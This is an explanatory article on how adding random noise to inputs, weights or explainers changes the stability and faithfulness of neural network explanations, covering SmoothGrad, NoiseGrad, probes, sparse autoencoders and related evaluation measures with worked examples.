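# Injected Noise and the Stability of Neural Network Explanations

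## What is being explained, and where noise can be added

Neural networks turn inputs into outputs using millions or billions of numerical weights. Training sets these weights automatically, and nobody can read them as a line of reasoning. An explanation is a simpler description of part of the computation, such as a heat map over the pixels of a photograph or a list of concepts that one layer appears to represent. Researchers use explanations to look for errors and hidden biases. People affected by automated decisions, such as loan applicants turned down by a bank's model, may want them too.

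Such explanations are often fragile. A barely visible change to the photograph can produce a very different heat map, and training the explanation method again can produce a different list of concepts. Some remedies add random noise somewhere in the process, usually numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution whose standard deviation, σ, is the noise level. The resulting explanations tend to be more stable, and the ones that are pictures tend to look cleaner. Researchers disagree about whether they are also more correct.

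### Attribution maps, probes and sparse autoencoders

An attribution map gives each input feature a score, meant to show how much that feature mattered to the network's output. An attribution method is then a function Φ that takes a network f and an input x and returns one number per feature. For an image the features are pixels, so the scores form a picture of the same size. The simplest attribution map is the input gradient, the derivative of an output score with respect to each feature:

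Φᵢ(f, x) = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, illustrate the gradient with one pixel of a cat picture. If raising the pixel's red value from 232 to 233 lowers the cat score from 96.5% to 96.4%, with everything else unchanged, the gradient for that value is roughly −0.1 percentage points per step. One forward and one backward pass through the network yield the derivatives for all pixels at once, so nobody computes a whole map by changing pixels one at a time. Each derivative still measures only the effect of a tiny change to one value while all the others stay fixed.

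Other attribution methods compare the input with a reference input, so their scores depend on the reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example of f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a straight line from the reference to the input, gives the scores (½, ½) if the reference is (0, 0) and (0, 1) if it is (1, 0). These scores explain the change in f from different references, so two maps can disagree without either being wrong.

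A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from a network's hidden activations, the numbers that its intermediate layers produce. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) writes it as a classifier g from the activations of layer l, f_l(x), to a property z. For a yes-or-no property, with h standing for the activations, a common linear form is

P(z = yes) = s(w·h + b)

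where s squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and w and b come from labelled examples. Suppose the property is whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and a layer has only two units. With h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum is 1.5 and the probe puts the probability of a plural at about 82%. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version, and reported that classes become easier to separate with a straight boundary in deeper layers. A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information. Whether the network makes any use of it is a further matter.

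A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a learned dictionary that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, out of a stock of many thousands. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard recipe:

h ≈ Dz, with z = E(h), found by minimising ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The columns of D are the feature directions. The code z holds the strength of each feature and consists mostly of zeros, E is the encoder that computes the code, and λ sets the size of the penalty for using features. Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and h = (1.2, 1.6). The codes (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (0, 0, 2) both reconstruct h perfectly, but the penalty is 2.8λ with two active features and 2λ with one, so training favours the single feature. Researchers name a feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most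 strongly. A dictionary without the direction (0.6, 0.8) would reconstruct this h equally well from two features, and its user would explain the same layer differently.

### Stability under which change?

Stability is how little an explanation changes under a specified change to the input, the training run or the explainer's own random draws. An explanation can be stable under one of these changes and unstable under another. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) uses a scheme from Freiesleben and Grote that requires anyone who calls something robust to state what should stay the same, what varies, how far it varies, and how much change is tolerable. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reserves "stability" for changes to the input and uses "robustness" for changes to the function, the data or the explainer's settings, while many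 other papers treat the words as synonyms.

**Small random changes to the input** are the easiest to test. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to an input several times and rescales each attribution map so that its scores sum to 1. The robustness score is 1 minus the average divergence between the original map and the noisy ones, so a score near 1 means that the map barely changed. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, instead average the rank correlation between the original input's map and the maps at neighbouring points, discarding neighbours on which the network changes its prediction. They also warn that the score can depend strongly on how the neighbours are generated. Their own neighbours lie close to real data, where the network has had some training, while those made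 with plain Gaussian noise may not.

**Adversarial changes to the input** are those that someone picks to do the most damage. An attacker can leave a prediction alone and greatly change its explanation, as *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out. The matching measure is a worst case. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the map within a radius r of the input:

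max over ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖

They estimate it by random sampling, which finds only the worst of the points it tries. A determined attacker may find a worse one, so a low estimate is weaker evidence than a low true value would be.

**A new training run** can also change the explanation. Cross-seed stability is the degree to which runs that differ only in random seed give the same explanation or features. If the network is retrained, two different attribution maps may both be right, since the two networks may compute their answers differently. With SAEs, the network usually stays fixed and only the dictionary is retrained, so a change in the network can't explain the differences. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one component of the language model Llama 3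 8B and found that different seeds shared only 30% of the features. Researchers get such figures by pairing the features of two dictionaries by the angle between their directions, then counting or averaging the good matches. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, refine this by scoring each feature on the probability that a similar one reappears in an independent run.

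**The explainer's own random draws** can change an explanation even when the network, the input and every trained part stay the same. Shapley values, a popular kind of attribution, average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be added. Ten features already have 3.6 million orders, so programs sample some of them. Sarpong and Commey note that the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of sampled orders, so sampling four times as many halves the typical error. More computation therefore brings the estimate closer to the exact Shapley value, but it does not show how well that value describes the network.

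### Faithfulness, and why looks are no guide to it

Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation describes what the network computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a language model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who relies on a prediction about reoffending.

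Asking people which explanation looks better therefore cannot measure faithfulness. If viewers already knew how the network worked, they would not need the explanation. Mucsányi and colleagues add that a person who inspects a picture and its heat map cannot see what the network is doing. If the map highlights the animal, the viewer approves, even if the network relied on the grass behind it. They call this confirmation bias. The warning applies strongly to noise methods, since much of their appeal is that they produce cleaner heat maps.

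Tests of faithfulness have to involve the network. A common approach is to intervene, by changing some inputs or internal parts, and to compare the change in output with what the explanation implied. Yeh and colleagues measure the gap as infidelity. For a random perturbation I of the input, it is the expected value of

(I·Φ(f, x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The term I·Φ is the change in output that the map predicts, and the bracket is the change that occurs. The score depends on the choice of perturbation, so the same map can score well with one perturbation and badly with another. Faithfulness has no single agreed definition, and Jacovi and Goldberg recommend judging it by degree rather than as yes or no, arguing that any simplification loses something.

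Many tests of faithfulness assume, as Jacovi and Goldberg reconstruct them, that a network reasons similarly about similar inputs to which it gives similar outputs. On that assumption, an explanation that changes sharply between two such inputs is suspect. These tests are much better at disproving faithfulness than proving it, since a proof would require checking a vast number of inputs. The assumption can also fail. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, observe that variation between neighbouring explanations may come from the explainer or from the classifier's own decision boundary. The gradient of the function x₁x₂, for example, is (1, 1) at the point (1, 1) and (0.9, 1) at the point (1, 0.9), so a method that returned (1, 1) at both points would be more stable but less accurate.

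Stability can still be informative when it has been verified for a faithful quantity. The gradient at a single point puts almost no limit on how the function behaves a short distance away. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves that knowing the gradient is also locally stable narrows down the function, even among all differentiable functions with bounded gradients. However, the proof applies to the network's actual gradient and does not extend to a map that is stable because of later processing.

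### The constant map

An attribution method that returns the same map for every input and every network shows clearly that stability is not enough. Its max-sensitivity is zero, no attack or change of seed alters its map, and it uses no random draws, but the map contains no information about any network. Yeh and colleagues note that such a constant explanation is optimal under their sensitivity measure, and Laugel and colleagues say the same of an explainer that repeats one explanation "no matter how wrong it is". If the map were a soft bright patch in the middle of the frame, it would even look plausible on many photographs, because photographers tend to centre their subjects.

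A map can get the best possible input stability score without describing the network. Suppose one network computes 2x₁, another computes 2x₂, and the constant map is (1, 1) for both. At the input (1, 1), the map predicts that the output will drop by 1 when either feature is set to zero, but the true drop is 2 for the feature the network uses and 0 for the other. If each feature is equally likely to be the one set to zero, the infidelity is 1 for both networks. The input gradients, (2, 0) and (0, 2), have an infidelity of zero. Because the networks are linear, these gradients are also the same at every input, so they tie with the constant map on input stability, and only a test that uses the network can distinguish them.

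Other definitions of stability have the same problem. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) calls an explanation stable if adding further features to the selected ones leaves the prediction unchanged, so an explanation that selects every feature is trivially stable. Scores that combine stability with other properties are also vulnerable. The auditing framework with the Gaussian test combines robustness and fidelity into a weighted "Trust Score". A constant map gets full marks for robustness, so with equal weights it scores one half before fidelity is added.

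Real methods can approach this extreme. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, for example, depend on the input but too little on the network. The method is a variant of the input gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, and it became popular for its crisp pictures of objects. When researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, the maps kept the outlines of the objects. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that the method is close to an edge detector.

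### Where noise enters

An experimenter can add noise at many points between the training data and the explanation. Faithfulness is always relative to a given network, so it matters whether the noise changes the network, the explainer (the procedure that turns a network into an explanation), or both.

| Where the noise goes | What it does | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Input, at explanation time | The explainer averages input gradients over noisy copies of one input, as in SmoothGrad | Explainer |
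| Input, at prediction time too | A majority vote over noisy inputs replaces the classifier, as in randomized smoothing | Both, if the explanation uses the same noise; otherwise the network in use |
| Input, in training | The network learns from noisy examples | Network |
| Hidden units | Random units drop to zero (dropout) or receive random offsets | Network, if in training; explainer, if only at explanation time; both, if in both |
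| Weights | Random offsets shift the weights | As for hidden units |
| Probe data | The probe learns from noisy inputs or activations | Explainer |
| Dictionary codes | The code z becomes partly random while the dictionary trains | Explainer |
| Ablation masks | A random choice decides which parts of the network to switch off | Neither, if the masks only test a finished explanation; explainer, if it trains against them |

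Adding noise during training produces a different network, which makes explanations hard to compare. Suppose a network trained on noisy images has steadier input gradients than an otherwise identical network trained without noise. Those gradients may describe the noise-trained network accurately and still reveal nothing about the other one. The steadier gradients help someone who can deploy the new network, but not an auditor who has to explain a network already in use.

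When only the explainer changes, the network being explained stays the same, so the comparison is fair. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) tests its explainer, SNRE, this way. SNRE describes a region of inputs, a region of outputs and a selection of explanatory features. The experiment held the network fixed, added increasingly strong Gaussian noise to SNRE's training inputs, and compared each resulting explainer with the one trained on clean data. On a dataset of mushrooms, the regions overlapped almost completely at every noise level, which is good evidence of stability under noisy training data. However, the experiment compared the explainers with each other and not with the network, so the result would have been the same if both had been wrong in the same way.

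Even the first row of the table is disputed. Some researchers hold that averaging over noisy inputs describes a smoothed function (the network's average output over those inputs) rather than the network itself.

Noise can also be part of the metric used to evaluate an explanation. To judge an SAE, researchers often replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much of the network's performance remains, on a scale from 0 (the layer is ablated) to 1 (the layer is intact). Barez and colleagues list several accepted ways to ablate the layer: replacing its activations with zeros, with their average, or with Gaussian noise that has the layer's own statistics. Suppose the network has a loss of 2.0 when intact and 2.2 with the reconstructions. If ablating the layer gives a loss of 6.0, the SAE scores 0.95; if a less damaging ablation gives 4.0, the same SAE scores 0.90.

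## The view that averaging over noise removes error from the explanation

On one view, the erratic part of an attribution map is a kind of measurement error. An input gradient describes the network at one exact input, and nearby inputs have quite different gradients. Averaging over many of them cancels whatever they do not share. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) popularized this idea with *SmoothGrad*. Their evidence was mostly visual, and others later developed better mathematical arguments for it.

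### A derivative that fluctuates

Smilkov and colleagues took a photograph x, drew one random change ε with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel value, and moved in a straight line from x to x + ε. The two ends look the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the line correctly. The researchers plotted the derivatives of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of a single pixel, each as a fraction of the largest derivative in the whole map. All three fluctuated strongly, so a pixel could look important in one image's map and unimportant in the map of an image that looks the same.

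Ordinary training does not prevent this, because it rewards correct scores without directly constraining derivatives. Many networks also use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The score's derivatives therefore jump wherever a unit switches on or off.

Smilkov and colleagues left two hypotheses open. The scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case the noisy map is faithful and cleaning it would destroy information. Or the fluctuations might be "essentially meaningless", in which case the average gradient over nearby inputs would be a better guide than the gradient at any one of them. They favoured the second hypothesis but called it a conjecture, and added that the method might work for another reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

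Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, complained that researchers had built many attribution methods on such hypotheses without rigorously verifying them. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a 10-by-10 patch of random values, which carried no information about the label. The network's accuracy hardly changed, but its input gradients inside the patch were nonzero. Kim, Koo and colleagues concluded that gradient maps can be misleading, and attributed this to irrelevant features that pass through the ReLU units along with relevant ones.

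That conclusion goes too far. A nonzero derivative in the patch means that the score would change if the patch changed, which may well be true of a network whose training never pushed the relevant weights to zero. The gradient would then accurately describe a useless sensitivity. Averaging would cancel that sensitivity only if its sign kept changing between nearby inputs.

### The method and its settings

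SmoothGrad adds fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel value, computes the input gradient of the noisy image, repeats this n times and averages the results pixel by pixel:

SG(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Averaging doesn't change the network or its prediction. It can also be applied to other attribution methods, and Smilkov and colleagues used it with Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.

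They expressed the noise level as a percentage of the range between the image's lowest and highest values, so 10% means σ = 0.1 for pixels that run from 0 to 1. With Inception v3, an image classifier, noise of 10% to 20% gave maps that were reasonably sharp and kept the structure of the photograph, though the best level varied from image to image. They saw little change beyond about 50 samples. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so it is about 14% of the spread of a single gradient with 50 samples and 10% with 100, a difference that is hard to see in a heat map. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, still used 10% noise and 50 copies to make their heat maps less noisy and "more visually appealing".

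Smilkov and colleagues evaluated SmoothGrad entirely by eye, because they considered how to evaluate maps quantitatively an unsolved problem. They inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged SmoothGrad more coherent than the raw gradient or Integrated Gradients, meaning that the highlights fell on the object. For images with two objects, they subtracted the map for one class from the map for the other and judged that SmoothGrad separated the objects better. The improvement was largest when the object stood against a uniform background. They also found that adding noise during training made the maps cleaner still. These judgements all concern how the maps look, so they are not evidence of faithfulness.

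In a benchmark in *Playing the network backward* (2026), SmoothGrad with 50 samples and 10% or 15% noise beat the raw gradient on all six scores that measured localisation or the effect of removing pixels. One localisation score, which rewards maps that fall on the labelled object, rose from 0.36 to 0.56. One removal score, where lower is better, fell from 2.32 to 1.91. Integrated Gradients, which also averages many gradients but takes them along a line from a black image to the input, scored about the same as the raw gradient. Averaging alone is therefore not enough, and it seems to matter that the samples surround the input. However, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through the network by special rules and adds no noise, did better than SmoothGrad on five of the six scores.

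### The exact gradient of the smoothed function

The theoretical case starts from the smoothed function, the network's average output over noisy copies of the input. With E for the average over the noise,

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

Increase feature i by a small step h. The smoothed output changes by the average of f(x + ε + h·eᵢ) − f(x + ε), where eᵢ is a step of length one along that feature. Dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero gives

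∂f_σ(x)/∂xᵢ = E[∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ]

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side. With unlimited samples, it equals the exact gradient of the smoothed function, and with a finite number it is an unbiased estimate of that gradient. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves the same identity by writing the smoothed function as a convolution, a weighted average with Gaussian weights.

The derivation swaps the order of differentiation and averaging. This is valid for ReLU networks because their scores have kinks but no jumps, and a noisy input has zero probability of landing exactly on a kink. The swap fails for a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1. The gradient of such a classifier is zero almost everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns zero even though the average output changes gradually near the decision boundary.

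A function of one variable shows what averaging can achieve:

f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(50x)

As x goes from 0 to 1, the output climbs from 0 to about 1, and the ripple never moves it more than 0.1 from a straight line. The slope, however, is 1 + 5·cos(50x), which swings between −4 and 6. Averaging a wave cos(kx) over Gaussian noise multiplies it by exp(−k²σ²/2), so the averaged slope is

1 + 5·exp(−1250σ²)·cos(50x)

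| Noise level σ | Range of the averaged slope |
|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | −4 to 6 |
| 0.01 | −3.4 to 5.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 everywhere |

Averaging with σ = 0.1 multiplies the ripple in the slope by exp(−12.5), or about four millionths. At x = π/50, roughly 0.063, the raw slope is −4, which implies that raising x by 0.5 would lower the output by 2. The output actually rises by 0.51, close to the 0.5 implied by the averaged slope. But when x rises by only 0.001, the output falls by 0.004, as the raw slope implies, and the averaged slope has the wrong sign. Calling the ripple an error therefore assumes that the user wants to know about the larger changes.

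The figures in the table assume unlimited samples. Under noise of 0.1, the individual slopes have a standard deviation of about 3.5, so an average over 50 samples has a typical error of 0.5. Reducing that error to 0.05 takes 5,000 samples. A map that has stopped changing visibly may still be some way from the average it estimates.

### The best straight-line fit

SmoothGrad can be described as a linear fit to the network's outputs near an input, as well as the gradient of a smoothed function. LIME, a popular explanation method, perturbs an input many times, records the network's outputs and fits a simple model to them, usually a linear one. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved that C-LIME, a variant that draws Gaussian perturbations and fits a linear model by least squares, converges to the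 same map as SmoothGrad.

The fit looks for an intercept b and weights w that minimise

E[(f(x + ε) − b − w·ε)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives E[ε·f(x + ε)] = σ²w. The intercept drops out because the noise averages to zero. Stein's lemma, a standard fact about Gaussian variables, then supplies the link to gradients:

E[ε·f(x + ε)] = σ²·E[∇f(x + ε)]

It follows from integration by parts, since the derivative of the Gaussian density is the density multiplied by −ε/σ². Combining the two equations gives w = E[∇f(x + ε)], which is SmoothGrad. Someone who can query the network but has no access to its gradients can therefore estimate the same map from its outputs.

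Agarwal and colleagues checked the theorem on small networks, using one synthetic dataset and two real ones about company bankruptcies and online purchases. The two explanations were close after about 100 perturbations. Agarwal and colleagues also showed that the number of samples SmoothGrad needs for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, which is encouraging for images because they have many features.

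Infidelity, a measure from Yeh and colleagues, compares the change in output that a map implies with the change that occurs. The same algebra shows that SmoothGrad minimises infidelity when the perturbations are Gaussian with the same σ. This is probably the best argument that averaging improves faithfulness as well as appearance. In the ripple example with σ = 0.1, at the point where the raw slope is −4, the raw slope has an infidelity of 0.255 and the averaged slope 0.005. However, the best map depends on the size of the perturbations. With perturbations of 0.001, the averaged slope scores 0.000025 and the raw slope practically zero, so the raw slope is more faithful by this measure.

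### Why the averaged map changes slowly

Stein's lemma also explains the stability of SmoothGrad. Suppose that no gradient of the network is longer than L. Pick any direction u in which to measure the map and any direction v in which to shift the input, both of length one. As the input moves along v, the component of the averaged map along u changes at the rate

E[(u·∇f(x + ε))·(v·ε)] / σ²

The first factor is never larger than L, and the average size of v·ε is σ·√(2/π). The rate is therefore at most √(2/π)·L/σ, and a shift of length d moves the whole map by at most about 0.8·L·d/σ. Doubling the noise level halves this bound, which does not depend on the number of pixels. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) uses the same integral to show that the outputs of a smoothed classifier change slowly, and *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference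 for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) gives its dependence on σ explicitly. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) shows that the lemma also gives a 1/σ bound for small changes in the network's weights.

Agarwal and colleagues give the constant as 0.5 instead of 0.8, which is too small. For f(x) = |x|, the gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so L is 1, and the averaged gradient rises through zero at a rate of about 0.8/σ. Their proof loses a factor of 2 when it converts the difference between two Gaussian densities into total variation distance, which is half the integral of the absolute difference. This error does not affect the equivalence with C-LIME. In their experiments, too, the maps of neighbouring inputs became nearly identical with a large enough sample.

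The guarantee is weak for photographs. Two maps whose lengths are at most L cannot differ by more than 2L, so the bound adds information only for shifts shorter than about 2.5σ, which is 0.38 at σ = 0.15. If a shift of that length is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, each value changes by about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. Actual changes in the map can be much smaller than the bound. In the ripple example, a shift of 0.063 can change the raw slope from 6 to −4. The averaged slope changes by less than 0.00004, while the bound on that change is about 3.

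### Absolute values, squares and variances

These results all concern signed gradients, but many published maps discard the sign. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They suggested that the sign depends on context, since brightening a pixel of a ball may raise the score when the ball is lighter than its background and lower it when the ball is darker.

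Taking absolute values after averaging only changes how the map is displayed. Taking them before averaging prevents positive and negative fluctuations from cancelling, and Sarpong and Commey point out that the result is then not the gradient of any smoothed model. Squaring before averaging has the same effect. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, define SmoothGrad-Squared as the average of squared gradients and report that it was the default in the open-source SmoothGrad code, although the original SmoothGrad paper does not describe it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) instead uses the name for the square of the averaged gradient. Another variant, VarGrad, uses the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average.

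The differences are large even for the one-variable example. With σ = 0.1, the plain line and the rippled line give:

| Quantity | f(x) = x | f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(50x) |
|---|---|---|
| Average slope (SmoothGrad) | 1 | 1 |
| Square of the average slope | 1 | 1 |
| Average absolute slope | 1 | 3.2 |
| Average squared slope | 1 | 13.5 |
| Variance of the slope (VarGrad) | 0 | 12.5 |

The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so SmoothGrad-Squared, as Hooker and colleagues define it, is the squared SmoothGrad map plus VarGrad. In this example, 12.5 of the 13.5 comes from the ripple that signed averaging removes. In Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain test, the squared and variance versions far outperformed plain SmoothGrad. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that fluctuations are error, which gives no reason to prefer a map that adds them back.

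*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) makes two claims about these methods, that VarGrad is independent of the gradient and that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) repeats the first. It is correct in a specific sense. Adding 3x to a function of x raises every slope by 3 and leaves the variance unchanged, so VarGrad ignores the general level of the gradient and responds only to how the gradient varies. For a smooth function and a small noise level, a Taylor expansion gives

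VarGradᵢ ≈ σ² · Σⱼ (∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)²

For f(x) = x², the second derivative is 2 and VarGrad is 4σ² everywhere, including at x = 0, where the slope is 0, and at x = 10, where the slope is 20. In the table, VarGrad is 0 for a line of slope 1, so it cannot be another estimate of a smoothed model's gradient, which is how Sarpong and Commey describe it.

The formula linking VarGrad to second derivatives fails for the networks and noise levels that people use in practice. Away from its kinks, a ReLU network has second derivatives of zero, so the formula gives a VarGrad of zero. But the function |x|, which two ReLU units can compute, has a VarGrad of 1 at x = 0. The formula can also fail for smooth functions if the noise spans several ripples. For the rippled line at σ = 0.1, it gives values between 0 and 625, depending on x, while the true value is 12.5 at every x.

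The second claim is mistaken. It rests on expanding SmoothGrad as a series, with the raw gradient as the first term and higher derivatives in the later terms. The series is valid for sufficiently smooth functions and small enough noise, but the sum can still be smoother than the raw gradient because the later terms can cancel its fluctuations. This happens in the ripple example, where the terms multiply the ripple by 1 − 12.5 + 78.1 − …, which sums to exp(−12.5). Stopping after two terms would suggest that averaging makes the ripple more than eleven times larger.

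### Noise in the weights

*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) applies noise to the network's weights instead of the input. It multiplies every weight by a random number with mean 1, computes the attribution map of the altered network, and averages the maps over many such networks. If the maps are signed gradients, their average is the gradient of the altered networks' average output, by the same argument as before. FusionGrad adds noise to both the inputs and the weights, at half the usual level for each.

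Bykov and colleagues set the noise level by increasing it until the network has lost about 5% of its accuracy advantage over guessing. A classifier with 90% accuracy on ten equally common classes, where guessing gives 10%, would drop to 86%.

They tested the methods on handwritten digits pasted onto randomly chosen photographs, so that the background carried no information about the digit. The averages over 256 test images were:

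| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

Faithfulness correlation measures how well the summed scores of a random set of pixels track the change in output when those pixels are replaced. Before rounding, SmoothGrad gained 0.005 over the raw gradient on this measure and FusionGrad gained 0.028, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Max-sensitivity fell by 23% with SmoothGrad and 80% with FusionGrad. Noise therefore made the maps much more stable but, by this measure, only slightly more faithful. The gain in localisation was larger, and the random backgrounds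 make it more meaningful than it would be on ordinary photographs. However, a network can still respond to an uninformative background, as Kim and colleagues showed with their patch.

Bykov and colleagues also doubt that SmoothGrad works by removing meaningless fluctuations. They found that noise of 10% to 20% is enough to push images across the decision boundary and significantly reduce accuracy. They hypothesize that SmoothGrad collects strong gradients from the steep region around the boundary, and they designed NoiseGrad to do the same by moving the boundary towards the image. The original experiment gives this some support. Smilkov and colleagues showed fluctuations at a noise level of 0.01 but recommended averaging over noise of 10% to 20%, which is 10 to 20 times larger if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Cancelling the fluctuations in their plot should not take that much noise. NoiseGrad's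 good scores don't show which explanation is right, because averaging over weights would also cancel erratic gradients.

### How averaging over inputs differs from map blurring

SmoothGrad differs from blurring a finished map, although Smilkov and colleagues describe it as smoothing with a Gaussian kernel, which image editors also use to blur photographs. Blurring a map mixes each pixel's score with those of its neighbours. SmoothGrad averages each pixel's derivative separately over many noisy versions of the whole image, with a new pass through the network for each version.

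A linear network shows how SmoothGrad differs from blurring the gradient. Suppose five pixels in a row have the weights (0, 0, 3, 0, 0). The gradient equals these weights at every input, so SmoothGrad returns (0, 0, 3, 0, 0) at any noise level. Blurring over three neighbouring pixels returns (0, 1, 1, 1, 0), which gives credit to two pixels that don't affect the output. Agarwal and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad is proportional to the true weights for any linear function, and they treat this as a sanity check. The raw gradient also passes, so the check shows that averaging does no harm for linear functions but not whether it helps for others.

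Some measures of map quality do not distinguish averaging over noisy inputs from blurring the map. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) estimates a map's noise variance with a three-by-three filter that responds to abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The score is −log₁₀ of that variance, so each extra point means a tenfold reduction. SmoothGrad scores higher than plain Integrated Gradients. But a light blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours using weights of 1, 2 and 1 in each direction, cuts the filtered variance of independent pixel noise by a factor of 256. This adds 2.4 points to the score of any map whose estimated variance comes from such noise, without another pass through the network.

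## The view that a smoothed explanation describes a different function

SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of the smoothed function f_σ, but people use the original network f to make decisions. A bank scoring a loan application, for example, runs f on one exact input. The smoothed function is a surrogate that resembles f but can behave differently. If the gradient's rapid fluctuations are a real property of f, averaging them away produces an explanation that is accurate for f_σ but not for f.

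Software computes a network's gradient exactly, apart from rounding, so fluctuations in the gradient reflect real, sharp bends in the network's score. Suppose a small rise in declared income lowers an applicant's score, but a large rise increases it. An auditor would want to find that dip, and a gradient averaged over a wide range of incomes would hide it.

### Robust explanations, free or at a cost

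Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model already gives robust explanations. They also prove that averaging a non-robust model over nearby inputs makes its explanations strictly more robust. However, they prove for SmoothGrad that an explanation can become less faithful as it becomes more robust. Their experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures supported the theory. They present the trade-off between faithfulness and robustness as new, although *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* had derived a trade-off between the accuracy and robustness of attribution maps in 2021.

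Low curvature can explain how an explanation becomes more stable without becoming less faithful. If a network's gradient changes by at most H per unit of distance, a shift of length r changes the gradient map by at most H·r. Yeh and colleagues show that the map's infidelity has an upper bound proportional to H², so low curvature makes the raw gradient both stable and faithful. They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors. The training reduced the raw gradient's max-sensitivity from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. Adding SmoothGrad lowered infidelity only to 0.35. Part of the improvement may be due to scale, because infidelity is measured in squared units of output and a flatter network's output changes less.

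The robust model itself can be much less accurate. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared two ordinary ImageNet classifiers with versions trained to resist small adversarial changes. Accuracy dropped from 69% to 51% for GoogLeNet and from 76% to 56% for ResNet-50. But the robust networks' raw gradients were far more stable. The rank correlation between gradient maps from before and after adding noise to an image was about 36 times higher for the robust networks than for the ordinary ones. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the average for the ordinary networks must have been below 0.03.

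Other results make the link less certain. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* found that adversarially trained models had more robust attribution maps on smaller datasets but not on larger ones. This is hard to reconcile with the ImageNet results, unless the two studies disturbed the images or compared the maps differently. *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) also disputes the link. A flatter classification loss around an input is associated with more robust classification, but the paper found that more robust explanations did not necessarily come with a flatter explanation loss.

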